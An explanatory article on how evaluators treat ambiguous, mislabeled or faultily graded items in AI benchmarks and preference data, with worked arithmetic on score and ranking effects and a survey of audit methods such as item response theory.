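# Dropping, relabeling or giving partial credit to ambiguous items in AI evaluations and reward data

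## What is an ambiguous item, and what can be done with it?

An ambiguous item is a question with more than one defensible answer. Such items occur in benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what AI models can do, and in reward data, which are the judgments and answer keys that developers use to train models toward better responses. Evaluators and developers can keep an ambiguous item as it is, drop it, give credit for several answers, or change the question or its key. Their choice affects how capable a model appears and, in training, what it learns to do.

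### From an item to a score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its answer key, the material used to grade it. The key may be a reference answer, a letter in a multiple-choice test, or a suite of tests that code has to pass.

In one item from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the model must work out how much he pays. The answer key is 7. The model writes its solution in ordinary text, so the grader has to extract the answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that takes the last number in the response and gives a score of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise.

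Accuracy is the mean of these ones and zeros. If x_j is a model's result on item j and the benchmark has N items, accuracy is (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N. A model that earns 1 on 870 of 1,000 items has an accuracy of 87%.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Under exact matching against a single reference, a defensible answer that differs from the key scores 0, the same as nonsense. Smaller, overlapping shares used "soft" matching (20.9%), another language model as judge (17.1%) or human ratings (13.0%). Soft matching, as the paper defines it, gives partial credit toward one exact answer, so it makes no allowance for a second correct answer.

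### From a preference pair to a reward

Many chatbot requests, such as a request for a comforting message, have no reference answer. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, since both responses may be right or both may be wrong.

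The rating scale also affects whether annotators can record a tie. A five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" has a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no middle, so annotators must lean one way. In early work at Anthropic, developers used an eight-point scale and then reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training.

Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot toward responses that score well. In areas such as mathematics, the reward can instead come from automatically checking answers against a key, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

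A flawed benchmark item distorts a model's score, which misleads people comparing models but leaves the model unchanged. A flawed preference pair or answer key used in training distorts the learned reward, and this changes the model itself.

### Four conditions that look alike

When a sensible response gets a bad grade, there are four common explanations.

In the plainest case, the item has one correct answer but the answer key is wrong. Truong and colleagues found an example among the clinical questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. The answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise, but it rises.

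An underspecified question lacks a piece of information needed to decide between answers. Other clinical items in MMLU depend on a ranking, such as the "second most common" something, that varies by place and year, but they specify neither. Prompts in preference data have the same problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed. One example is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server. The other printed a database command prompt and waited for input. Both readings of the request are reasonable, and an annotator who had one in mind would rate the other response lower.

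Sometimes the prompt is clear but people want different things from the response. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply discusses a list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends. Some readers want the list and others don't. More careful annotators would not resolve the disagreement, because nobody has made a mistake.

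*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement between annotators into noise and signal. Noise comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines and can be fixed, while signal comes from the annotators' own beliefs and experience and is worth recording. The distinction is sound but harder to apply than it looks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many apparent differences of taste have other causes. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so they disagree about the instructions and perhaps not about the response. Others may have no view and pick an answer only because the task requires one. A divided vote therefore does not by itself establish a real difference of taste.

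The last condition is a faulty grader. The question about Peter's purchase is clear, and its key of 7 is correct because the popsicles cost $5 and the ice cream bars cost $2. But the grader that Truong and colleagues examined accepted "$7" and rejected the equally correct "$7.00".

An item is ambiguous when more than one answer is defensible, either because the question is underspecified or because people's tastes differ. An item with a wrong key or a faulty grader is not ambiguous, since it still has a single correct answer. If an item has two correct options and the key lists only one, the item is ambiguous, because the key is incomplete rather than wrong. The term "flawed item" covers all of these cases.

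Published taxonomies do not all make these distinctions. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) separates bad keys from ambiguity. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) is finer, with separate categories for an unclear question, several correct options and a wrong key. But *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) puts incorrect reference solutions, ambiguity and missing assumptions into a single class, "benchmark error", and separates only grader errors. The percentages of "errors" reported in different papers may therefore cover quite different problems.

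### Why a hard item is none of these

A hard item has one defensible answer, a key that matches that answer and a grader that recognizes it. Models get the item wrong because they cannot solve it. The physics paper reserves the term "model error" for this kind of failure, the only kind a benchmark is meant to record.

If nearly every model earns 0 on an item, the item may be very difficult or its key may be wrong, and it is hard to tell which from the scores alone. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning built from existing exams, reviewers went back to the original exam materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions included some that were just difficult and some that depended on an image or on another exam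 question. Dropping every question the models failed would also have removed the difficult ones, which the benchmark needs to tell a strong model from a weak one.

### One question, four choices

The clearest collection of truly ambiguous items is in *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). It draws on NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions that a model must answer without a supplied passage. Annotators searched for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions, and where they found several, they wrote a clearer version of the question for each answer. *AmbigQA* reports that over half of the questions in NQ-Open are ambiguous. About half is a fair summary, since the share with several answers was 47% in the training set, about 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set. These figures count questions that are ambiguous, not questions with wrong answer keys. Many of the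 ambiguities were subtle, and people noticed them only when they looked at the evidence.

One of the questions is "When did the simpsons first air on television?" The *Dataset Card for AmbigQA* lists the original NQ-Open key as December 17, 1989, when the half-hour series began in prime time. The family had already appeared on television on April 19, 1987, in an animated short on *The Tracey Ullman Show*. Both dates are defensible. Suppose one model gives the 1989 date and another gives the 1987 date.

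Leaving the item in means keeping the original key and accepting the noise it adds. A model that answers 1989 scores 1, and a model that answers 1987 scores 0. NQ-Open accepts a match with any listed reference answer, but this question has only one. A model that has learned both dates has to guess which one the key contains.

Dropping, or voiding, an item means removing it from the score. Neither model gains or loses on it, and the benchmark is one question shorter. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) did this in the part of its study on questions with a single answer, using only the NQ-Open questions that the AmbigQA annotators had marked as unambiguous. It did so to separate a model's uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about what the question means, but this excluded around half of the questions.

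Partial credit comes in more than one form. The simplest is to accept either date, so that both models earn 1. AmbigQA's own scoring is stricter, because there a model should produce the full set of answers. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

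A response that gives only one of the two dates has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of about 0.67. A response with both dates scores 1, and one with both dates plus a wrong third date scores 0.8. The one-date response therefore gets full marks under one version of partial credit and two thirds under another, depending on what the evaluator decides a good answer to a vague question should contain.

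Relabeling means changing the key or rewriting the item. A new key suits the lactate item, where the old key was false, but on an ambiguous item it replaces one arbitrary choice with another. If someone argued that "first" means earliest and changed the key to April 19, 1987, the two models' results would reverse, but the 1989 answer would be no less defensible than before. Rewriting the item works better. One of the AmbigQA rewrites is "When did the Simpsons first air as a half-hour prime time show?", to which only the 1989 date is correct, and the other specifies the animated short. The old responses are then of little use, since the 1987 model was answering a different question, so both models have to answer again.

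| Choice | Credit for "December 17, 1989" | Credit for "April 19, 1987" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave in | 1 | 0 |
| Drop | not scored | not scored |
| Partial credit, either date accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Partial credit, F1 against both dates | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Relabel, key changed to the 1987 date | 0 | 1 |
| Relabel, question rewritten to specify the half-hour show | 1 (on a new run) | 0 (on a new run) |

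People sometimes call this kind of remedy "splitting" the item. That can mean dividing the credit among several answers to one question, which is partial credit, or dividing one vague question into several clear ones, as the AmbigQA annotators did, which is a form of relabeling. Only dividing the question changes the number of items. If one item about *The Simpsons* becomes two, the subject counts twice as much in the average unless each new item is given half the weight.

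### The same choices in reward data

The four choices also apply to preference pairs, with small changes. Suppose the two dated responses form a pair, and three of five annotators prefer 1989 while two prefer 1987. Leaving the pair in usually means taking the majority vote, so the training data show the same win for 1989 as they would after a unanimous vote. Developers can also drop the pair. Zhang and colleagues note that the original public release of HelpSteer2, Nvidia's preference dataset, excludes samples with high disagreement. Partial credit corresponds to recording a tie or a soft label, here a 60% probability that the 1989 response is better. Relabeling would mean collecting new judgments, perhaps with a prompt that specifies which broadcast the user has in mind.

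Ghafouri and colleagues would match the treatment to the cause of the disagreement rather than apply any one of these to every item. They recommend excluding or down-weighting a judgment when the annotator had no real preference, and repairing the instructions when the instructions caused the disagreement. They would keep a genuine preference as a training signal, using methods that can represent more than one point of view. On their advice, the count alone isn't enough to decide how to treat the three-to-two vote, because it doesn't show why the annotators disagreed.

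## How does each choice change a score, in arithmetic?

How much each choice changes a model's benchmark score depends on how many items are flawed and how often the model's answers match the existing keys of those items. The algebra is the same whether the items are ambiguous, have wrong keys or have faulty graders.

### The formulas

Take a benchmark of N items and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the share that are flawed, which makes ρN flawed items and (1 − ρ)N sound ones. Four more quantities are needed:

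- a is a model's accuracy on the sound items.
- g is the rate at which its answers match the existing key on the flawed items.
- r is its accuracy on those same items after relabeling.
- c is a constant credit that the evaluator gives every model on every flawed item, whatever it answered.

If the evaluator leaves the flawed items in, the model earns a(1 − ρ)N points on the sound items and gρN on the flawed ones. Dividing by N gives a score of (1 − ρ)a + ρg. Dropping the flawed items removes gρN points and ρN items, so the score is a. Constant credit replaces g with c, and relabeling replaces it with r.

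On an ambiguous item, g is how often the model picks the same defensible answer as whoever wrote the key. On an item with a wrong key, it is how often the model repeats the key's mistake. This rate can be well above zero. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models modify real software and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken because of vague prompts and faulty tests, yet the best models pass 80.3% of them all. Solving every sound task would earn a model only about 70 points, so at least 10.3 points must come from broken tasks, which puts g at 0.103/0.30, or about 34%, at minimum. Part of this comes from broken tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

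The closest published precedent for these formulas is in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which expresses an image classifier's accuracy as a weighted average over correctly labeled and mislabeled images. The paper excludes images for which human reviewers could not agree on a single label, because it was unclear how to score them, so its results cover only wrong labels, not ambiguous items.

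### A worked example

Suppose 30% of the items are flawed. Model A gets 90% of the sound items right (a = 0.90) but matches the key on only 10% of the flawed ones (g = 0.10). Model B has a = 0.84 and g = 0.40. After the evaluator rewrites the flawed items and runs both models again, A gets 85% of the rewritten items right and B gets 80%.

| Choice | Formula | Model A | Model B | A's lead, in points |
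|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in | (1 − ρ)a + ρg | 66.0% | 70.8% | −4.8 |
| Drop | a | 90.0% | 84.0% | +6.0 |
| Half credit (c = 0.5) | (1 − ρ)a + ρc | 78.0% | 73.8% | +4.2 |
| Relabel | (1 − ρ)a + ρr | 88.5% | 82.8% | +5.7 |

B ranks first only when the flawed items stay in. Keeping them lowers a score by ρ(a − g) relative to accuracy on sound items, a drop of 24 points for A and 13.2 for B. A loses more because it disagrees with the bad keys more often.

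The relabeling row depends on the models answering again. If the evaluator had only replaced each wrong key with a different answer and regraded the old responses, no response could match both keys, so g + r could not exceed 1. B matched 40% of the wrong keys, so its r could be at most 0.60 and its score at most 76.8%. A's lead would be at least 11.7 points.

Relabeling changes a leave-in score by ρ(r − g), so a model that gains credit on some items and loses it on others can end up with about the same score. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because an image classifier got them wrong. In the half that comes from the ImageNet dataset, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo regraded the best of 103 classifiers on the images that contained one of ImageNet's classes, accepting only the classes that human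 annotators had found in them. The classifier's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit on 26% of its earlier errors, worth about 9 points, and lost credit on 13% of its earlier successes, worth about 8.

Guo also tried accepting both the old and new labels, without excluding the images that contained none of the classes. The same classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under this rule the flawed items contribute ρ(g + r), so every model's score stays the same or goes up. The rule suits ambiguous items, where both answers are defensible. But most of these items had wrong labels, so the rule still gives credit for wrong answers.

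### When the order reverses

Suppose again that A is better than B on sound items. Leaving the flawed items in puts B ahead when

ρ(g_B − g_A) > (1 − ρ)(a_A − a_B)

The left side is what B gains by matching more of the flawed keys, and the right side is A's lead on the sound items, scaled by their share of the benchmark. In the example, B gains 0.3 × 0.30, or 9 points, on the flawed items and A gains 0.7 × 0.06, or 4.2 points, on the sound ones, so B leads by 4.8 points overall.

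Solving for ρ gives the share of flawed items at which the two models tie:

ρ* = (a_A − a_B) / [(a_A − a_B) + (g_B − g_A)]

Here that is 0.06/0.36, or about 17%. With fewer flawed items than that, A would have stayed in front.

Since g_B − g_A cannot be more than 1, a share ρ of flawed items can never overturn a lead larger than ρ/(1 − ρ), which is about 5.3 points at ρ = 0.05. A real case would usually fall well short of this limit, because reaching it requires one model to match every flawed key and the other to match none.

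The gap in g between models has to be measured. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answer patterns of 114 models to find probable wrong keys in seven benchmarks. On the preference benchmarks, one reward model agreed with those keys 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether the model had trained on overlapping data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. A 40-point difference in g would let that model overturn a lead of about 2 points if 5% of the items were flawed, and about 17 points if 30% were.

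Northcutt and colleagues' comparison of 34 ImageNet classifiers shows why a small ρ often does little harm to a ranking. Reviewers had found a clear replacement label for 2.9% of the images kept in the analysis. On those images alone, correcting the labels moved NASNet from 1st to 29th and ResNet-18 from 34th to 1st. Reviewers had checked corrections suggested by ResNet-50, which may have favored the ResNets. But on the full test set, removing the errors left the ranking largely unchanged.

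Northcutt and colleagues then raised ρ by randomly removing correctly labeled images. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once originally mislabeled images made up about 9% of the set. This is the same condition with r in place of g, so relabeling can also rank models differently from dropping. It may do so because the models really differ in ability on the relabeled items.

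A reversal also appears in *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules for writing exams. GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 87.8% to 86.5% on all the questions from 12 benchmarks, but Gemini led by 96.1% to 95.8% after the researchers dropped every question that broke two or more rules. GPT-5 stayed ahead, 91.6% to 90.9%, in random subsets of the same size, so the smaller number of questions does not explain the change. GPT-5's overall lead must therefore have come from the dropped questions. This is limited evidence of a distorted ranking, because the rules cover ambiguous wording but also things like numerical options in the wrong order. A question can break two rules and still have one correct answer, so GPT-5 may have earned some of its lead.

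### Why dropping and constant credit agree

Under constant credit, A's lead over B is

[(1 − ρ)a_A + ρc] − [(1 − ρ)a_B + ρc] = (1 − ρ)(a_A − a_B)

The credit c cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Since 1 − ρ is positive, the model with the higher accuracy on sound items always comes first, as it would if the evaluator dropped the flawed items. Only the gap shrinks, in the example from 6 points to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. With c = 0 the scores are 63.0% and 58.8%, and with c = 1 they are 93.0% and 88.8%. The choice of c can therefore move both scores by up to 30 points without affecting the comparison, but it can change whether a score passes a fixed threshold.

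The result holds only if the same items are flawed for every model and every model gets the same credit on them. Most partial-credit schemes don't meet the second condition. If the evaluator accepts either date for the *Simpsons* question, or scores the response with F1, the credit depends on what the model wrote. The term for the flawed items then differs between models and can change their order, just as g can.

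### When the ambiguity belongs to the response

The first condition fails when the response is ambiguous rather than the item. For example, one model may plainly refuse a clear safety prompt, while another gives a reply so garbled that a judge cannot call it safe or harmful. Such ambiguous replies are common in the safety benchmarks that Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran on small language models in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. The share of ambiguous results then varies by model.

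Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts. Model X gives 40 safe, 10 harmful and 50 ambiguous responses. Model Y gives 60 safe, 30 harmful and 10 ambiguous ones.

| Treatment of ambiguous responses | Model X | Model Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful (c = 0) | 40% | 60% | Y |
| Half credit (c = 0.5) | 65% | 65% | tie |
| Count as safe (c = 1) | 90% | 70% | X |
| Drop | 80% (40 of 50) | 66.7% (60 of 90) | X |

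If s is a model's share of safe responses, m its share of ambiguous ones, and c the credit for each ambiguous response, its score is s + cm. X's lead over Y is therefore −20 + 40c points, which is positive when c is above one half. The credit no longer cancels because X receives it on 50 prompts and Y on only 10.

Dropping ambiguous responses also affects the comparison, because X's score then rests on 50 prompts and Y's on 90, so the two models have in effect taken different tests. Dropping a model's ambiguous responses gives the same score as giving each one partial credit equal to the model's safe rate on its clear responses, which is 0.80 for X and 0.67 for Y. That would be reasonable if the ambiguous responses were safe about as often as the clear ones, but we can't tell from the counts whether they are. Y gave more safe responses and X gave fewer harmful ones, so which model is safer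 depends on how the ambiguous responses would affect a user, which can't be determined by choosing a value of c.

### What dropping costs in precision

Dropping items also leaves a smaller sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one such draw to another, is then

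SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

for a model with accuracy p on n questions, each scored 0 or 1. SWE-Bench Pro gives realistic numbers. At 80% accuracy on 731 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/731), or about 1.5 points. Dropping 30% of the tasks leaves 512 and raises it to about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval widens from roughly ±2.9 points to ±3.5.

If accuracy stays the same, dropping a share ρ of the items multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − ρ). The factor is 1.2 for a 30% cut and 1.4 for a 50% cut. Removing every ambiguous question from NQ-Open would take a cut of about half. But accuracy may change when items are dropped, and scores near 100% vary less. If the model passed 90% of the 512 remaining tasks, its standard error would be 1.3 points.

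The same figures also roughly apply to the gap between two models. Models tend to miss the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes some of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the gap is then about the same as that of a single model's score. A gap between two models scoring near 80% would then have to be about 2.9 points to be distinguishable from chance on the full set, and about 3.5 points on the reduced set.

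Half credit has the same drawback. It keeps all 731 items in the average, but the flawed ones carry no information about which model is better, so the gap between models shrinks along with the noise. Miller also notes that the formula above makes the error bar too wide when some scores are fractions. With 80% accuracy on the sound tasks and half credit on the rest, the formula gives 1.7 points, while the actual spread of the scores gives 1.3.

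A standard error measures random noise, not the bias from leaving flawed items in. If the benchmark in the worked example had 731 items, B's false lead of 4.8 points would be nearly three standard errors and would pass an ordinary significance test. Adding more items with the same share of flaws would make the false lead look more certain without reducing it.

Lost precision is easier to recover. Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and Wang found that in paired comparisons this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces that noise. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Dropping 30% of the items raises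 the variance by 43%, so in that example asking every remaining question twice would recover slightly more precision than was lost.

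## How are ambiguous items found and told apart from wrong keys?

To use the formulas above, an evaluator must already know which items are flawed. MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions, many of which only a specialist can check, so auditors usually start from results they already have. They look at which models got each item right and ask reviewers to read only the items with odd patterns.

### Item response theory

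Psychologists developed item response theory for human exams. It treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the ability of the test taker and a few properties of the item. In the common two-parameter version, that chance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, β (beta) is the item's difficulty and α (alpha) is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Discrimination is how steeply the chance rises with ability. On an item with β = 0 and α = 1, a weak model at θ = −2 has a 12% chance and a strong one at θ = 2 has an 88% chance. With α = 2 the chances are 2% and 98%, so the item separates the two models better.

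Researchers estimate these quantities from a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. A computer searches for the values that make the table most probable. The estimate of a model's ability draws on its results on many items, so auditors can compare its result on any single item with that estimate.

If α is negative, the curve slopes downward, so stronger models are less likely to be marked correct. At α = −1, the weak model has an 88% chance and the strong one has 12%. A wrong key can produce this pattern. On a four-option question, weak models guess and match the wrong key about a quarter of the time, while strong models hardly ever match it because they work out the true answer. If the item is hard but the key is correct, the curve usually slopes upward, because weak models fail and the strongest begin to succeed.

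Ambiguous items don't all produce the same response pattern. If strong models split evenly between two defensible answers, their accuracy levels off near 50%. If nearly all of them prefer the answer that the key leaves out, accuracy falls as models get stronger, just as it does with a wrong key. Land and Bikel found such a case in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. James hires a carriage from 5 PM to 9 PM. One hour is free, the first paid hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The key is $75, from 15 + 30 + 30, but 107 of 134 models, including all the strongest reasoning models, chose $105, from 15 + 30 + 60. An auditor who saw only these responses would have suspected a wrong key. Land and Bikel find the models' reading more natural but accept that the sentence allows both.

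### The audit of 114 models

Land and Bikel audited 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four are preference benchmarks, which test whether a model can pick the better of several responses. The others are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. They used a panel of 114 models, excluding any whose pattern of right and wrong answers nearly duplicated another's.

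They used a four-parameter version of the theory, which adds a floor, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling. The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key, so it should be close to 1 for a sound item and close to 0 for a wrong key. Estimates of the ceiling itself turned out to be unstable. Land and Bikel instead fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared the fits:

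Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which measures how well a curve fits the models' answers. A positive Δℓ means that a curve where better models are less likely to match the key fits the answers better. This check flagged 874 of the 19,164 testable items.

To check the flags, GPT-5.4 read the models' arguments for and against each key and classified the item as correctly labeled, mislabeled or subjective. "Subjective" means that both responses are acceptable, so it is the category closest to ambiguous. Among the top 200 flags, 95% were mislabeled, but that figure excludes subjective items. Of all 874 flags, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% is roughly 550 items, so the method missed around four in ten of the flawed items.

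Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key is a cruder method, but it did nearly as well. Its precision in the top 200 was 91.5%, which suggests that this disagreement provides most of the evidence.

Land and Bikel give no total for the ambiguous flags but note that they cluster toward the bottom of the ranking. Their hand review of the stronger flags suggests that the share of flags that are ambiguous varies a lot between benchmarks. All 16 of the stronger flags in MATH were trivially ambiguous, with two options that gave the same answer in different notation, such as "20" and "20%". Of the three in GSM8K, one was the carriage question and the other two had wrong keys. In one of those two, two neighbors each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. The key is 150, and the right answer, 240, isn't among the options.

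Every generative model in the panel disagreed with the key on another 27 items, which Land and Bikel left out of the curve fitting and read by hand. They judged 22 to be mislabeled and 5 subjective. Many of the 22 come from a preference benchmark that pairs a very short response with a detailed one into which its makers had tried to insert factual errors. In one case, Land and Bikel prefer a detailed recipe for escargot to a one-sentence summary. Most readers probably would too, but someone who cares mainly about accuracy could defend a few of the original labels, so calling a key wrong on a preference item is partly a judgment of taste.

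The method may also raise false alarms. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions tested, although Land and Bikel, who could not judge such questions without specialists, assumed that all the GPQA keys were correct. On these six questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models converged on a tempting alternative to the keyed answer. If the keys are right, the strong models made the same mistake, and the response data cannot distinguish that from a wrong key.

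The audit needs a large panel of models. Precision in the top 100 flags was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with half of them, but it fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Removing GPT-5.4, the judge, from the panel left precision at 98%, so the method does not depend on the judge's own answers. The judge could still share a bias with the rest of the panel.

### A simpler test on nine benchmarks

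Without fitting a curve to each item, Truong and colleagues calculated each item's average correlation with the rest of its benchmark and ranked the items from lowest to highest. If an average score is a fair summary of ability, a model that gets one item right should be more likely to get any other item right, so no two items should be negatively correlated. Experts read the 50 lowest-ranked items in each of nine benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, general knowledge, Thai-language exams and AI safety. The often-quoted precision of 84% (42 of 50 items) comes from the best of the nine benchmarks and counts ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grader faults together.

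One of the ambiguous items, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype of a woman. The prompt asks in heavy slang for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that missed the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better than models that understood it. Truong and colleagues point out that a sound item can also have a negative correlation if it tests a skill quite unlike the rest of the benchmark.

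In their most striking result, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the benchmark was fixed and the second-highest afterwards. Ambiguity probably had little to do with this. In a separate check of the first 100 questions, about 30 were invalid. Roughly 28 of those were grader faults like the rejected "$7.00", while only about one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. A model that solves the problems but writes its answers in an unexpected format would rank very low under such a grader. Strong models also get nearly perfect scores on GSM8K, so a small correction can move a model many places in the ranking.

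Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Their precision on GSM8K improved with more models and with more developers, since models with similar training tend to give similar answers.

### When every model rejects the key

A stricter approach is to flag an item only when all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in a preprint dated December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all 12 gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong for 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining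 two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

So at least 91% of the disputed keys were wrong. But the test missed 60% of the errors that people had already found. MMLU-Redux, the expert review introduced in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and the models unanimously opposed only 34 of them.

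Those 51 matter more for rankings than the 63 do. All 12 models gave the same answers to the 63 disputed questions, so correcting the keys adds 61 points, about 1.1% of the benchmark, to every model's score and cannot change the models' order. Wrong keys can favor one of these models over another only on items they answer differently, and a search for unanimous disputes skips those items.

The 63 do not show that agreement among models proves a key wrong, because models do not make their mistakes independently. If they did, a dozen of them would almost never settle on the same wrong option. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked about 1,000 short answers as passing or failing, and disagreed with the reference mark on 154, 159 and 169 of them. All three disagreed with it on the same 89 answers, compared with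 about four expected if their errors were independent. Borderline answers and mistaken reference marks may explain part of this roughly twentyfold difference.

When a panel of models unanimously disagrees with a key, the chance that the key is wrong also depends on how often the models give the same wrong answer to sound items, which is likely to be more often on a hard benchmark. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and the panel unanimously gives the true answer on 40% of them, as it did for the known errors in MMLU. The panel then disputes 20 wrong keys. If it also agrees on a wrong answer for 0.2% of the 950 sound items, it disputes about two correct keys, and 91% of the disputed keys are wrong. If it does so for 2% of the sound items, it disputes 19 correct keys, and only 51% of the disputed keys are wrong.

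Results from medicine look more like the second case. *From Small to Large* (2026) identified 94 questions that all 12 models missed and on which at least eight chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5, auditing the questions without seeing the models' answers, found something wrong with 59 of them (63%). Its own answer matched the majority's on only 45. Because the auditor is also a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the 12 models, so even these figures could overstate how often the keys are wrong.

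Results from a small panel call for even more caution. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to check MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. On 134 of its 1,500 questions (8.9%), all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. The study calls these "candidates" for human review and does not count them as errors.

### The bias of a one-sided audit

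All these searches look for items on which models disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* also took this approach, with reviewers rechecking only the questions that at most one model had answered correctly. This kind of audit finds keys that wrongly lower a model's score but misses keys that wrongly raise it.

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys. A model correctly answers 855 of the 950 items whose keys are right. On the other 50, it gives the correct answer to 40, the key's wrong answer to 5 and a different wrong answer to 5.

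- Before the audit, the model earns 855 + 5 = 860 points, or 86.0%.
- If reviewers fix every wrong key on which the model disagreed, it gains the 40 true answers and keeps the 5 undeserved points, for 90.0%.
- If they fix all 50 keys, it loses those 5 points and scores 89.5%.

The one-sided audit overstates the model's score by half a point. In the earlier notation, the excess is ρg, the share of flawed items times the rate at which the model matches their keys, or 0.05 × 0.10. The excess can be much larger. OpenAI's estimates imply that at least 10.3 points of the top score on SWE-Bench Pro came from broken tasks, and an audit of only the failed tasks would leave all of those points in place.

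Comparisons between models are distorted more if the reviewers check only the items where one model disagreed with the key. Suppose a second model has the same totals, but its five matches with wrong keys fall on different items, and it gave the true answer on the five items where the first model repeated the key's mistake. The reviewers never check those five, so the second model gets no credit for them, and it also loses its own five undeserved points.

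| | Before the audit | First model's disputes fixed | All wrong keys fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 86.0% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Second model | 86.0% | 89.0% | 89.5% |

The model whose answers guided the audit now scores one point higher than an equally good model. A developer that audits a benchmark by studying its own model's failures would give its model this advantage even if every correction was right.

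The problem affects the score less when reviewers drop flawed items than when they relabel them. If they drop only the 45 flawed items that the first model disputed, it scores 860 out of 955, or 90.05%, compared with 90.0% if they drop all 50. The scores are close because the model keeps five undeserved points but would have earned most of them on sound items.

Reviewers can also read some items on which the models and the key agree. After *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models, its reviewers read 20 of the questions that every model got right and the 20 that models got wrong most often. They called for removing 2 questions and revising 19. Only 20 of those 21 could have come from the most-missed questions, so at least one was a question on which every model's answer matched the key.

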